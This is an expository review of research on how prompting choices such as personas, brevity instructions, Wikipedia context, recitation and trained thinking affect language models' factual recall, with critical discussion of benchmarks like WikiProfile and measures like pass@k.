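Prompt writers often name an author by giving the model a role, such as "You are an expert historian". The belief that this improves factual accuracy is mostly unfounded. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, put personas in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, and asked models from four families 2,410 factual questions. Adding a persona did not improve accuracy, and the effect of any particular persona was largely random. Claiming expertise did not help in the Wikipedia experiment either. The phrase in which the writer claims to be an expert editor named the same source as the plain phrase, but it lowered the TriviaQA score by 4.6 points, while the plain phrase raised it by one.

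Later studies disagree about whether personas are harmless. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a color, frequently lowered performance even in the largest models tested.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert persona and 66.3% with the longest. Because a multiple-choice test includes the right answer among the options, these results are weaker evidence about facts the model must produce unaided.

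The same personas had large effects on other tasks. A "safety monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas also raised scores for writing, extracting information and answering science questions, with another language model as the judge. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a tidier structure, which the judge scored higher, and say that the persona added no new facts. Someone comparing two answers by eye could easily mistake the better-organized one for the better-informed one too, which may be how expert personas got their reputation.

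Hu and colleagues suggest that accuracy may fall because a persona pushes the model into following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Consistent with this, the losses were larger in models with more training in following system prompts. However, two models trained on the output of a reasoning model improved on reasoning, coding and science with every persona, relevant or not. If a poet persona helps with code as much as a programmer persona does, the benefit probably comes from having more text before the question and has little to do with expertise.

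The mixture account gives a simpler reason to expect little from a persona. A chat assistant that plays a historian still writes a chat reply, so the persona hardly changes the weight on encyclopedia text. Encyclopedia articles don't open with the author's claim to be an expert, and web text that follows such a claim may be no more accurate than average.

### Instructions about length

A length limit can make a model leave out facts, because a reply of 80 words has room for fewer of them than one of 500. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested the effect of a note in an assistant's memory saying that the user likes short answers. It measured how many of the items critical to the user's decision appeared in 5,000 answers from five models. With the note, the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek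 V4 Pro's median answer shrank from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96% to 89%. The models included more of these items without the note, so they were able to provide the information.

The researchers wrongly predicted that the models would cut critical and optional items equally. DeepSeek V4 Pro's coverage fell by 7 points for critical items and 24 points for optional ones. Most of the loss occurred because the answers were shorter. Among answers of equal length, the note still raised the rate of missing critical items by 10 points for Gemini and 6 for DeepSeek, so a request for brevity can also change which items a model includes.

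Brevity also makes it harder to correct a false assumption. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with *Phare*, a set of tests from the AI-testing company Giskard. Some of the questions were based on satirical articles. One asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a certain party won the elections. One sample answer named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments. Instructions such as "Answer the question briefly" significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Explaining that the plan does not exist takes more words than naming a country. The result applies to misleading questions and does not show that models recall less when they have to answer honest questions briefly.

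For honest questions, the evidence favors short answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) asked for the same facts either one at a time or together in one long query. Most models got 30–50% right either way, but almost all did better with one question at a time. Within a long query, accuracy fell steadily from the first fact requested to the last. Accuracy also rose from about 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row. The study treats this as momentum, but if the questions in a query share a topic, the model may just know that topic well.

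*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three reasons why longer answers are less accurate. Early errors may lead to later ones, a long stretch of preceding text may make accuracy harder to maintain, or the model may state what it is surest of first and then have to fill the remaining space with facts it is less sure of. The third is a real danger when asking for a long article on an obscure subject, but it cannot easily explain the decline in accuracy within long queries, because those queries fixed in advance which facts the model had to give.

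*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from brevity. Limits such as 50 words for a mathematics problem raised the accuracy of large models by 26.3 points on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems, which Hakim selected because small models had done better on them than large ones. That selection alone should produce some improvement. Faghih and colleagues showed that rewording flips the grades of many individual questions, and on problems that a model mostly gets wrong, most flips are gains. Selection should also lower the small models' scores, since their successes helped to pick the problems, but they lost only 3.1 points under the same limits, so selection is probably not the whole explanation.

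Hakim applied the limits only to those 115 problems, so it is unclear whether brevity would help or hurt on the other 1,370. The large models overtook the small ones on school mathematics and science exam questions, where Hakim attributes the large models' errors to overlong reasoning. They fell slightly further behind on a reading test that supplies the relevant passage. When the prompt allowed only the final answer, accuracy fell for both large and small models, which suggests that the limits helped only when they left room for some working.

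## Restoring the encyclopedia passage around a fact

Naming Wikipedia in a prompt changed the wording of ChatGPT's explanations more than the accuracy of its answers. Supplying the actual Wikipedia text is a much larger change. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested models on each one with and without the text that comes before it, a passage of at least 30 words. A model that succeeds only with the passage probably failed to retrieve the fact without it, while one that fails both ways may never have learned the fact.

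### How the test works

In this experiment, a fact is a statement that links two entities in a fixed order. The subject comes first in the source text, and the object comes later. In the Oasis article, the band is the subject and the Boardwalk is the object. A direct question has the object as its answer, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" A reverse question has the subject as its answer, as in "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

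Two tasks give the model the passage. In the completion task, the model receives the article up to the missing name, so the prompt ends with the date of the first Oasis gig and the word "at". The contextual question keeps the rest of the passage but replaces the unfinished sentence with a direct question. Calderon and colleagues included it because chat models do not reliably continue documents and might finish the sentence sensibly without mentioning the club.

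Four more questions come without the passage: the direct question in two wordings and the reverse question in two wordings. The model answers each of the six tasks eight times at a temperature of 1, and another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, marks the answers. If $c_q$ answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the grade for the question is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Partly correct answers and non-answers don't count. With three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four of these others, the grade is 0.75.

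Let $E_f$ be the two tasks that supply the passage for a fact $f$, and $Q_f$ the four questions that do not. The definitions are then

$$f \text{ is encoded if } \exists\, q \in E_f : g(q) > \tau$$

$$f \text{ is known if } \forall\, q \in Q_f : g(q) > \tau$$

with the threshold $\tau$ set at 0.5. A model encodes the Boardwalk fact if most of its gradable answers are right in at least one of the passage tasks. It knows the fact only if most of its answers are right on every one of the four bare questions. A model that answers three of them perfectly and gets the fourth right exactly half the time does not know the fact.

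The researchers switched thinking off for the passage tasks but asked the bare questions both with and without it. The results sort each fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | With the passage | Without the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Right | Right without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Right | Right only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Right | Wrong even with thinking |
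| Encoding failure | Wrong | Wrong even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Wrong | Right only with thinking |

The model may have worked out a fact with the last profile from other facts, guessed it correctly, or stored it without either passage task detecting it. Each model failed with the passage but succeeded without the passage or any thinking on fewer than 0.5% of facts. Calderon and colleagues attribute these cases to sampling noise or marking errors.

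### Stored facts that the models could not recall

The benchmark, WikiProfile, also has a multiple-choice version of each bare question, which makes ten tasks per fact. The researchers ran it on 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million answers. The table shows results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts. Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

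| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| Gemma3-27b | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma3-1b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of all facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 87% of the facts it still missed with thinking, while Gemma3-1b had encoded 13% of those it missed. The usual explanation of a wrong answer, that the model never learned the fact, is therefore still right for a very small model.

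Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that increasing a model's size improves its storage of facts more than its retrieval of them. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some of that rise follows from the better encoding, because only a stored fact can count as a recall failure. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%. Retrieval therefore also improved a great deal with size in this family, although the largest model still recalled more than half of its encoded facts only with thinking or not at all.

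### Rare facts

Language models do worse on obscure facts, and researchers have usually attributed this to a limit on how much a model can store. To test that explanation, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-viewed fifth. They measured how many facts in each group a model encoded, and how many of the encoded facts it could recall without thinking.

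In the paper's text, the gap between popular and rare facts for Gemini-3-Pro is 5 points in encoding and 21.3 points in recall. The charts show almost exactly those gaps for Gemini-3-Flash, and gaps of 3.5 and 21.4 points for Gemini-3-Pro. The conclusion is the same with either pair. According to the charts, Gemini-3-Pro had failed to encode about four of every 100 rare facts, and had encoded but could not directly recall about 37. For popular facts, the numbers were about one and 17.

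The small gap in encoding is partly a ceiling effect, since two rates close to 100% cannot differ by much. A rare fact was six times as likely as a popular one to be missing from Gemini-3-Pro, but only about twice as likely to be inaccessible once encoded. Rarity therefore still affects storage, but that effect accounts for few of this model's errors. It accounts for many more in smaller models such as Gemma3-12b, which had a gap of 24.6 points in encoding and 22.5 in recall.

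### Reverse questions

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024) showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not go from B back to A. The WikiProfile results show that the problem persists in much stronger models. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 83% of its encoded facts, but both wordings of the reverse question for only 74%. Twelve of the 13 models had a clear gap in the same direction, while Gemini-2.5-Flash did almost equally well on direct and reverse questions.

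The gap disappeared when the models chose from four options. GPT-5 then scored 86.0% on direct questions and 90.7% on reverse ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions. In a summary published in August 2026, Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse "is a recall problem". They argue that a model that can recognize the right answer must hold the link between the two entities in both directions.

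The multiple-choice results don't fully support that conclusion. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can check it and each of the other bands in the direction it learned, from the band to the club. A model that stored the fact in only that direction could therefore pass the multiple-choice test and fail the open question, which is the observed pattern. The options can also make a reverse question easier. One question in the benchmark asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about the bassist.

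The gap between direct and reverse open questions looks solid. Restricting the comparison to encoded facts might have favored direct questions, because the passage tasks have the same answers as the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for people, places and other types of answer. Reverse questions remained harder in every comparison.

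### Rewording the question

Each bare question has two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one like something a person might type into a chat. For example, "three former members of Friends Again" becomes "the three guys from Friends Again". If recall depended on matching the wording of the training text, the version closer to Wikipedia should have done better.

It did not do measurably better. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking on four pairs of wordings (direct, reverse, and the multiple-choice version of each). None showed a significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests.

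These tests rule out a large average benefit from bringing a question closer to the source text, but a smaller effect may still exist. After correction for 104 tests, any one of them needs a p-value below roughly 0.00009 to count as significant. If a test treats the two wordings as separate samples of about 2,100 facts, with accuracy around 80%, it could easily miss a real difference of three or four points. The tests also compare totals, so they would miss a rewording that gained 50 facts and lost 50 others. Faghih and colleagues saw many changes of that kind on individual questions.

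This result matters for the claim that a new framing unlocks a model's knowledge, because a few words borrowed from Wikipedia made no detectable difference, while the preceding passage made a large one. The passage establishes the genre, but it also makes clear which Oasis is meant, states related facts, and reproduces wording that probably appeared in the model's training data. The experiment does not vary these separately, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the genre. An experimenter could separate them by supplying the same facts as a chat message, or by placing an encyclopedia passage about a different band before the question.

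The contextual question includes the encyclopedia passage but ends in an ordinary question that calls for a short answer. A model that succeeds on it has recalled the fact without writing any encyclopedia prose, so the content of the passage must account for at least part of its success. Calderon and colleagues suggest that context may also explain some cases where knowledge seems detectable only in a model's internal states, because the right prompt might bring out the same facts.

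### Guessing from the passage

The word "encoded" is misleading if a model can guess the missing name from the passage. Cao and colleagues found that BERT could often reconstruct a hidden answer from the text around it, and larger models guess better. The Oasis passage states that the band formed in Manchester in 1991, so a model that knew the city's music clubs but nothing about the band's first concert would have only a short list of names to choose from.

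Calderon and colleagues tried to remove such facts before testing any model. Gemini-2.5-Pro proposed 33,709 candidate answers from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. The researchers instructed it to avoid names that the earlier text gave away, such as "South Africa" after a statement that an airline is based in Johannesburg. It then checked each candidate with three separate prompts, including one about whether common sense or an educated guess would be enough, and 12,031 passed. The researchers drew 5,000 of these, and further checks on the questions left 2,150.

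The filter relies on a language model to judge what is guessable, and some of the examples in its instructions are lenient. One passage, rated an excellent test of knowledge, mentions "Fusarium wilt" before asking for the fungus that causes the disease, whose scientific name begins with *Fusarium*. Another asks which event a stadium in Athens hosted after its refurbishment, with "first modern Olympics" as the answer. The location hints at the Olympics, which is acknowledged in the instructions, but the item is accepted because the model still has to identify which Games.

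The weakest model in the study, Gemma3-1b, provides a rough check on whether the missing names in the finished benchmark can be inferred from the passages. It can read the passages and has some general knowledge, yet it gave the right answer in at least one passage task for only 14% of facts. It should have done better if most of the names followed from ordinary inference. Stronger models may guess better, so 14% is not an upper limit on guessing. The rise to 43%, 64% and 76% in the larger Gemma models could reflect more stored facts, better inference, or both.

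A closer control would, like the experiments on BERT, remove only what the model needs for recall. In the Oasis passage, an experimenter could replace the names of the band and its members with invented ones and keep Manchester, the dates and the rest of the text. A model that still answered "the Boardwalk" would probably be guessing from the city and the year, unless it had recognized Oasis from the remaining details.

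### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

The two definitions are lopsided. One success out of two makes a fact encoded, while one failure out of four makes it unknown. Suppose that the passage made no difference at all, and that a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks. The expected results would be

$$\text{encoded} = 1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%, \qquad \text{known} = 0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

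This is uncomfortably close to GPT-5's actual results of 95% and 62%.

Calderon and colleagues chose the difference on purpose. They argue that a model has stored a fact if it can reproduce it in any suitable context, but really knows the fact only if it can still produce it when the wording or direction changes. Both definitions are reasonable, but they describe different things, so subtracting one score from the other does not measure the effect of the passage.

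The invented example exaggerates the problem, because a model that fails to recall a fact when asked one way tends to fail when asked other ways. GPT-5 failed the direct questions for 17% of its encoded facts and the reverse questions for 26%. If these failures were independent, about 11% of the facts with any failure would have failed in both directions, but the actual share was 26%.

The published results also allow a fairer comparison. The next table covers only encoded facts, without thinking. Its last column is calculated from the profile percentages.

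| Model | Both direct questions right | Both reverse questions right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 86.9% | 81.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.0% | 74.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemma3-27b | 72.6% | 62.8% | 47.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro fell short on 26% of its encoded facts by the strict definition, but on only 13% when only direct questions count. For GPT-5, the figures are 35% and 17%. About half of the shortfall therefore comes from adding questions in the reverse direction, which the passage tasks never test. Calderon and colleagues could not include a reverse question with the passage because the passage usually contains the answer, often as the page title.

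The best estimate of what the passage itself adds is therefore 13–17% of encoded facts in these two models. This is probably a little high, because a fact needs only one success out of two to count with the passage, but two out of two without it. The gain is still far larger than the one or two points ChatGPT gained from "Answer according to Wikipedia", although the models and questions were different.

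The choice of threshold affects the results less than the lopsided definitions do. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, which a model can pass only if all of its gradable answers to a question are right. The strongest models still encoded nearly all of the facts, so their success with the passage does not come from getting only a narrow majority of answers right. More than 10% of facts were still accessible only through thinking. Eight answers per question were also enough to estimate the overall percentages to within about half a percentage point.

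Badly written questions could create false recall failures, because a passage may clear up an ambiguity that the bare question leaves open. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro answer every question using Google Search, and discarded the whole fact if the response contained a request for clarification or more than one possible answer. They then reviewed 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. In another sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had answered wrongly, they found three errors. These facts were the most likely to have errors, so faulty questions probably explain only a small part of the recall failures.

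Marking errors are an even smaller concern. A second marker based on GPT-5 agreed with Gemini-2.5-Pro on 98.2% of 4,160 answers, and in most of the disagreements one of the two had marked the answer partly right or ungradable.

### What thinking recovers

A user asking about the Boardwalk rarely has the right Wikipedia passage, and the next line of that passage usually contains the answer anyway. Thinking does not require the passage. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, including 58% for Gemini-3-Pro and 64% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1, which lacks this training and was instructed to reason step by step, recovered 34%.

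Thinking helps models answer direct questions almost as much as the passage does. It raised the share of encoded facts that Gemini-3-Pro recalled from 86.9% to 95.5%, and the share that GPT-5 recalled from 83.0% to 95.0%. The passage therefore has an advantage of only about five points over a direct question with thinking.

Calderon and colleagues report that thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. Those categories also had more failures to recover, and thinking did not recover a larger share of them. In Gemini-3-Pro, thinking added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, but it recovered 52% of the rare facts missed without thinking and 65% of the popular ones. In GPT-5, it added 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones, and it recovered a little over 70% of the missed facts in both directions.

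Calderon and colleagues believe that thinking mostly helps a model reach facts it already holds, rather than deduce facts it never stored. Their main evidence is that thinking rescued only about 5–15% of the facts that the thinking models had not encoded. For the strongest models, this figure depends on very few cases. Gemini-3-Pro failed to encode only about 40 facts in the benchmark, and thinking rescued about six of them. Each fact also takes a single step to state, so the benchmark offers little opportunity for deduction. Experiments on writing down related facts examine more directly how models reach stored facts.

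### Beyond Wikipedia

The 95–98% figure applies to facts that models had probably stored. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to give it priority in training data, and they wanted even small models to have something to recall. All the facts come from the opening paragraphs of articles. The "rare" ones come from pages with few readers, but each still concerns a subject with its own encyclopedia entry.

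A detail from a local newspaper or an equipment manual may have appeared once in the training text, or never. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, small models learned nothing about invented people whose biographies appeared too rarely. For such details, encoding failures could outnumber recall failures even in a large model, and no passage would help the model recall facts it had not encoded. The researchers built their pipeline so that others could apply it to different collections of text. Doing so would show how quickly the share of encoded facts falls outside Wikipedia.

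## Writing related facts before the answer

A user who doesn't have the Wikipedia passage around a fact can ask the model to write a similar one. For example, the model might write what it can about Manchester's clubs and bands of the early 1990s before naming the famous band that first played at the Boardwalk. If the same weights produce the notes and the answer, the notes add no outside information, so any improvement must come from better access to what the model already holds or from a better guess.

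### The two-step prompt

Between 2021 and 2024, several groups published prompts of this kind, all with the same two steps. Given a question $q$, the model first writes a text $z$, which may be a list of facts, a passage or a whole document. It then answers with both $q$ and $z$ in the prompt. Averaged over all the texts it might write, the probability of an answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_z P(z \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, z)$$

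The method works if the model writes helpful texts often enough to make up for the misleading ones.

*Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge* (Yu, An and Schubert, 2024) gives a complete example of its version of this method, PREP. The question is whether a golf ball or a clear vase is less likely to contain a material found in a pop-up mosquito net. The first prompt contains the question and an instruction to "list specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question" without answering it yet. The model wrote that such nets are typically polyethylene, polyester or nylon, that a golf ball has a rubber core and layers of plastic, and that clear vases are usually glass or sometimes acrylic. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the first prompt, then received this list, presented as relevant facts, followed by the question. It chose the vase, although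 its explanation began by calling the golf ball the less likely of the two.

Yu, An and Schubert used a second copy of the model because models seem to treat a user's text as more credible than their own earlier output. On 100 questions about materials, three models averaged 67.7% with the second copy and 59.7% when one copy did both steps in one conversation. Most of that difference came from one model, which scored 66% with the second copy and 46% without it, and each score has a margin of error of about five points. PREP scored nine points higher than direct questioning on these questions and zero to seven points higher on three published sets. All the questions were multiple choice or yes-or-no, so they are a poor test of whether a model can recall a name unaided.

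### What the early methods gained

The first of these methods used two different models. For *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write up to 20 statements about each question, after five handwritten examples. One example paired a sentence about the number of wings a penguin has with the statement that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a bird. A smaller model, T5, then read the question with each statement $k_m$ in turn, and once with no statement. It chose the answer that received the highest probability in any of these readings:

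$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \, \max_m \, P(a \mid k_m, q)$$

This rule favors statements that strongly support one answer, whether or not they are true. On a test of everyday numbers, GPT-3's statements raised T5's accuracy from 67.5% to 78.0%, while random sentences from GPT-3 raised it only to 68.5%, so the content of the statements mattered. But because GPT-3 wrote the statements, some of the gain may come from knowledge that T5 never had. On one general commonsense test, T5 did better when GPT-3 suggested answers (51.8%) than when it supplied statements (47.3%).

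In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had the same model write the related facts and answer the question. They compare the model to a student asked for the tenth decimal of π, who has probably never read a sentence stating that digit but may be able to recite the first ten decimals and read off the last. Their method, RECITE, shows the model a few questions paired with relevant passages, then has it write a passage for a new question. It samples 20 such passages, has the model answer the question from each one, and returns the most common answer. On Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, this raised the accuracy of four models by 2.9 to 4.4 points.

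The vote may account for much of that gain. For a model called UL2, Sun and colleagues report how often a single recitation contained the right answer to a TriviaQA question and how often the model then answered correctly. The right answer appeared in 41.5% of recitations, and the model got 81% of those cases right. It also got 20.7% right when the recitation lacked the answer. The formula for the two steps then gives

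$$0.415 \times 0.81 + 0.585 \times 0.207 \approx 0.457$$

A single recitation therefore led to the right answer 45.7% of the time, less than the 48.7% UL2 scored when asked directly. Only the vote over 20 recitations raised accuracy to 53.4%. The pattern was the same for OPT, the other model in this analysis: 42.6% for a single recitation, 45.9% for a direct question and 49.0% after the vote. The direct question had no vote, so the comparison can't show that reciting caused the improvement.

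Sun and colleagues ran a fairer test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. They compared recitation with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, choosing each method's answer by a vote over 20 attempts. Recitation scored 0.9 to 2.7 points higher in three models.

The researchers also tried to make the passages more varied without making them less accurate. They had the model sample Wikipedia-style headings instead of whole passages, then write the most probable passage under each heading. A heading consisted of an article title, section titles and a paragraph number. On Natural Questions, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 28.7% with ordinary recitation to 32.2%. PaLM's training text had mostly lacked section titles, so the researchers first trained it further on Wikipedia passages with their headings. That training may have strengthened its memory of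 the facts as well as taught it to use the headings.

The clearest early evidence comes from *Generate rather than Retrieve* (Yu, Iter and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a method called GenRead. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, was told to "Generate a background document to answer the given question", and then used that document to answer. In the main test without worked examples, the model wrote one document per question, always choosing the most probable token, so no answers were combined by voting. Accuracy rose from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQ, both sets of search queries. On Natural Questions, accuracy was only slightly higher, at 28.8%, when the model used a document found through Google instead.

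On TriviaQA, GenRead gained only 1.5 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that similarly small gains in strong models occur because trivia questions already contain a lot of context. A question that names a film's director, year and star already provides some of the information that a background document would.

Both groups argue that writing a passage resembles pre-training more closely than answering a question does, so the model makes better use of its weights. The results are consistent with this argument for changing the genre, but equally consistent with two other explanations. The passage may help because it states related facts, which would work as well in a plain list, or because the extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers.

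### Recitation and trained thinking

Many later models generate thinking before every answer without a special prompt. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether recitation still helps, using it as a baseline for their own training method. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct. PopQA is a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

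| Model and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 28.7 | 51.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to reason | 28.3 | 51.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, recitation | 34.8 | 57.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 30.8 | 50.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, its own thinking | 33.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, recitation | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.5 |

Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to reason didn't improve its scores, but prompting it to recite raised them by about six points on two of the three sets. Qwen3-8B, which was trained to think, did about as well with its own thinking as with recitation, with thinking slightly worse on Natural Questions and slightly better on the other two sets. A recitation prompt therefore seems most useful for a model that wasn't trained to think.

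These tests don't measure parametric knowledge alone, because every prompt also contained up to ten facts that the researchers had retrieved from the benchmark's documents, each written as a subject, relation and object. They removed any fact containing the right answer, but the others could still have helped. Even the direct question therefore came with some of the related information that a recitation is supposed to provide, and the gains could be larger or smaller without those facts.

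Ying and colleagues train a model to write the facts missing from a list of retrieved facts, and reward it when an unchanged copy of the original model then answers correctly. In a test with no retrieved facts, this training raised accuracy on a set of multi-step questions from 24.2% to 30.0%. GPT-4o classified over 80% of the added facts as coming from the model's weights, but that label covered everything GPT-4o could not derive from the retrieved list, including fabrications.

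A further test used only the added facts that were true. The researchers removed the object from each fact and asked models to fill it in. Untrained models with up to 72 billion weights got less than 27% right. The trained model got only 35.2% right, so it often could not complete a fact in isolation that it had written itself while working on a question.

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) measured the effect of trained thinking when models were given no retrieved facts. Thinking raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, and Olmo-3-7B-Think's from 41.4% to 55.1%. On Natural Questions, the two models gained 6.1 and 4.9 points respectively. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained less than a point on either set, possibly because it had stored fewer facts to recall.

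Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores on factual questions by another 0.8 points on average across four models that were already thinking, including GPT-5.2, but lowered mathematics scores in three of them. Ma and Hewitt conclude that these models, whose training in thinking emphasized subjects like mathematics, don't think about facts as well as they could. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the much harder SimpleQA.

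Training barely lengthened the model's thinking, from an average of 94 tokens to 107. Where training had turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model often just named the right answer sooner, without recalling more facts along the way, so thinking can evidently lead to better recall without looking better to a reader.

The figures above come from a lenient scoring method, in which another model first picks out the answer from the response. When the whole answer had to match exactly, the same training appeared to raise the TriviaQA score from 36.5% to 63.6%, but well over half of that larger gain came from giving answers in the expected form. RECITE and GenRead used exact matching, so part of their gains may also come from the form of the answers.

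### Thinking about simple questions

Thinking helps models solve mathematics problems because these have steps, but it also helps with questions that have none, such as who wrote a certain book. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Thinking to Recall*. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B because thinking can be turned on or off in each model without changing the weights. They asked the models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills names into fixed templates, and sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

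Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, often by more at larger values of $k$. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled pass@k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that thinking brings out correct answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it.

That phrase is too strong for 100 samples. If all 100 answers are wrong, the probability of a right answer on each try could still be as high as 3%. The comparison for Qwen3-32B is also flawed because it used different sampling settings in the two modes, as the developer recommends. The model chose from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability with thinking on, but only 80% with thinking off. The tighter limit excludes more improbable tokens, and at large $k$ a right answer often depends on those. Gemini-2.5-Flash had the same settings in both modes and still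 benefited from thinking.

To summarize each comparison in one number, Gekhman and colleagues averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$, giving larger values more weight:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{5050} \sum_{k=1}^{100} k \left( \frac{A_k}{B_k} - 1 \right)$$

Here $A_k$ is pass@k with thinking on and $B_k$ is pass@k with thinking off. About half of the total weight is on $k$ above 70. By this measure, weaker models benefited more, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker models hold more knowledge that they can't otherwise reach. But the measure divides each gain by the score without thinking, so a gain of the same size counts for more in a weaker model. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% improvement, while a rise from 50% to 55% counts as 10%.

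The gains do not depend on breaking a question into parts. All EntityQuestions items ask for a single fact, as do 903 of the 1,000 in SimpleQA-Verified. The gains were not measurably larger on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that its creators had labeled as needing reasoning or several steps than on the rest. There were few such questions, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed, but the improvement on simple questions is clear. Calderon and colleagues similarly found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that models trained to think could not recall directly.

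### Could the extra right answers be lucky guesses?

A model that gives 100 answers has 100 chances to be right by luck. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) develops this objection for mathematics problems. One set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and a model that had not been trained on the set got every problem right at least once within about 8,000 attempts. Pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts, approaches 100% as $k$ grows, as long as the chance of a right answer to each problem is above zero.

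They propose a stricter measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least a proportion $\tau$ of its attempts. If $G(\tau)$ is that share, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ, and the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as $k$ grows. At $k = 100$, 63% of the weight is on thresholds below 1% and 95% on thresholds below 3%. Pass@100 mostly measures how many questions the model gets right at least once or a few times in 100 attempts, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping $k$ between 2 and 32.

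Asking questions with many possible answers can reduce the problem. If a model guesses evenly among 30 possible answers, pass@100 is about 97%, compared with about 1% for 10,000 possible answers. Gekhman and colleagues used four such relations from EntityQuestions: a book's author, a person's spouse, a performer's record label and a product's manufacturer. They left out relations such as a person's profession, where a model can do well by guessing common professions.

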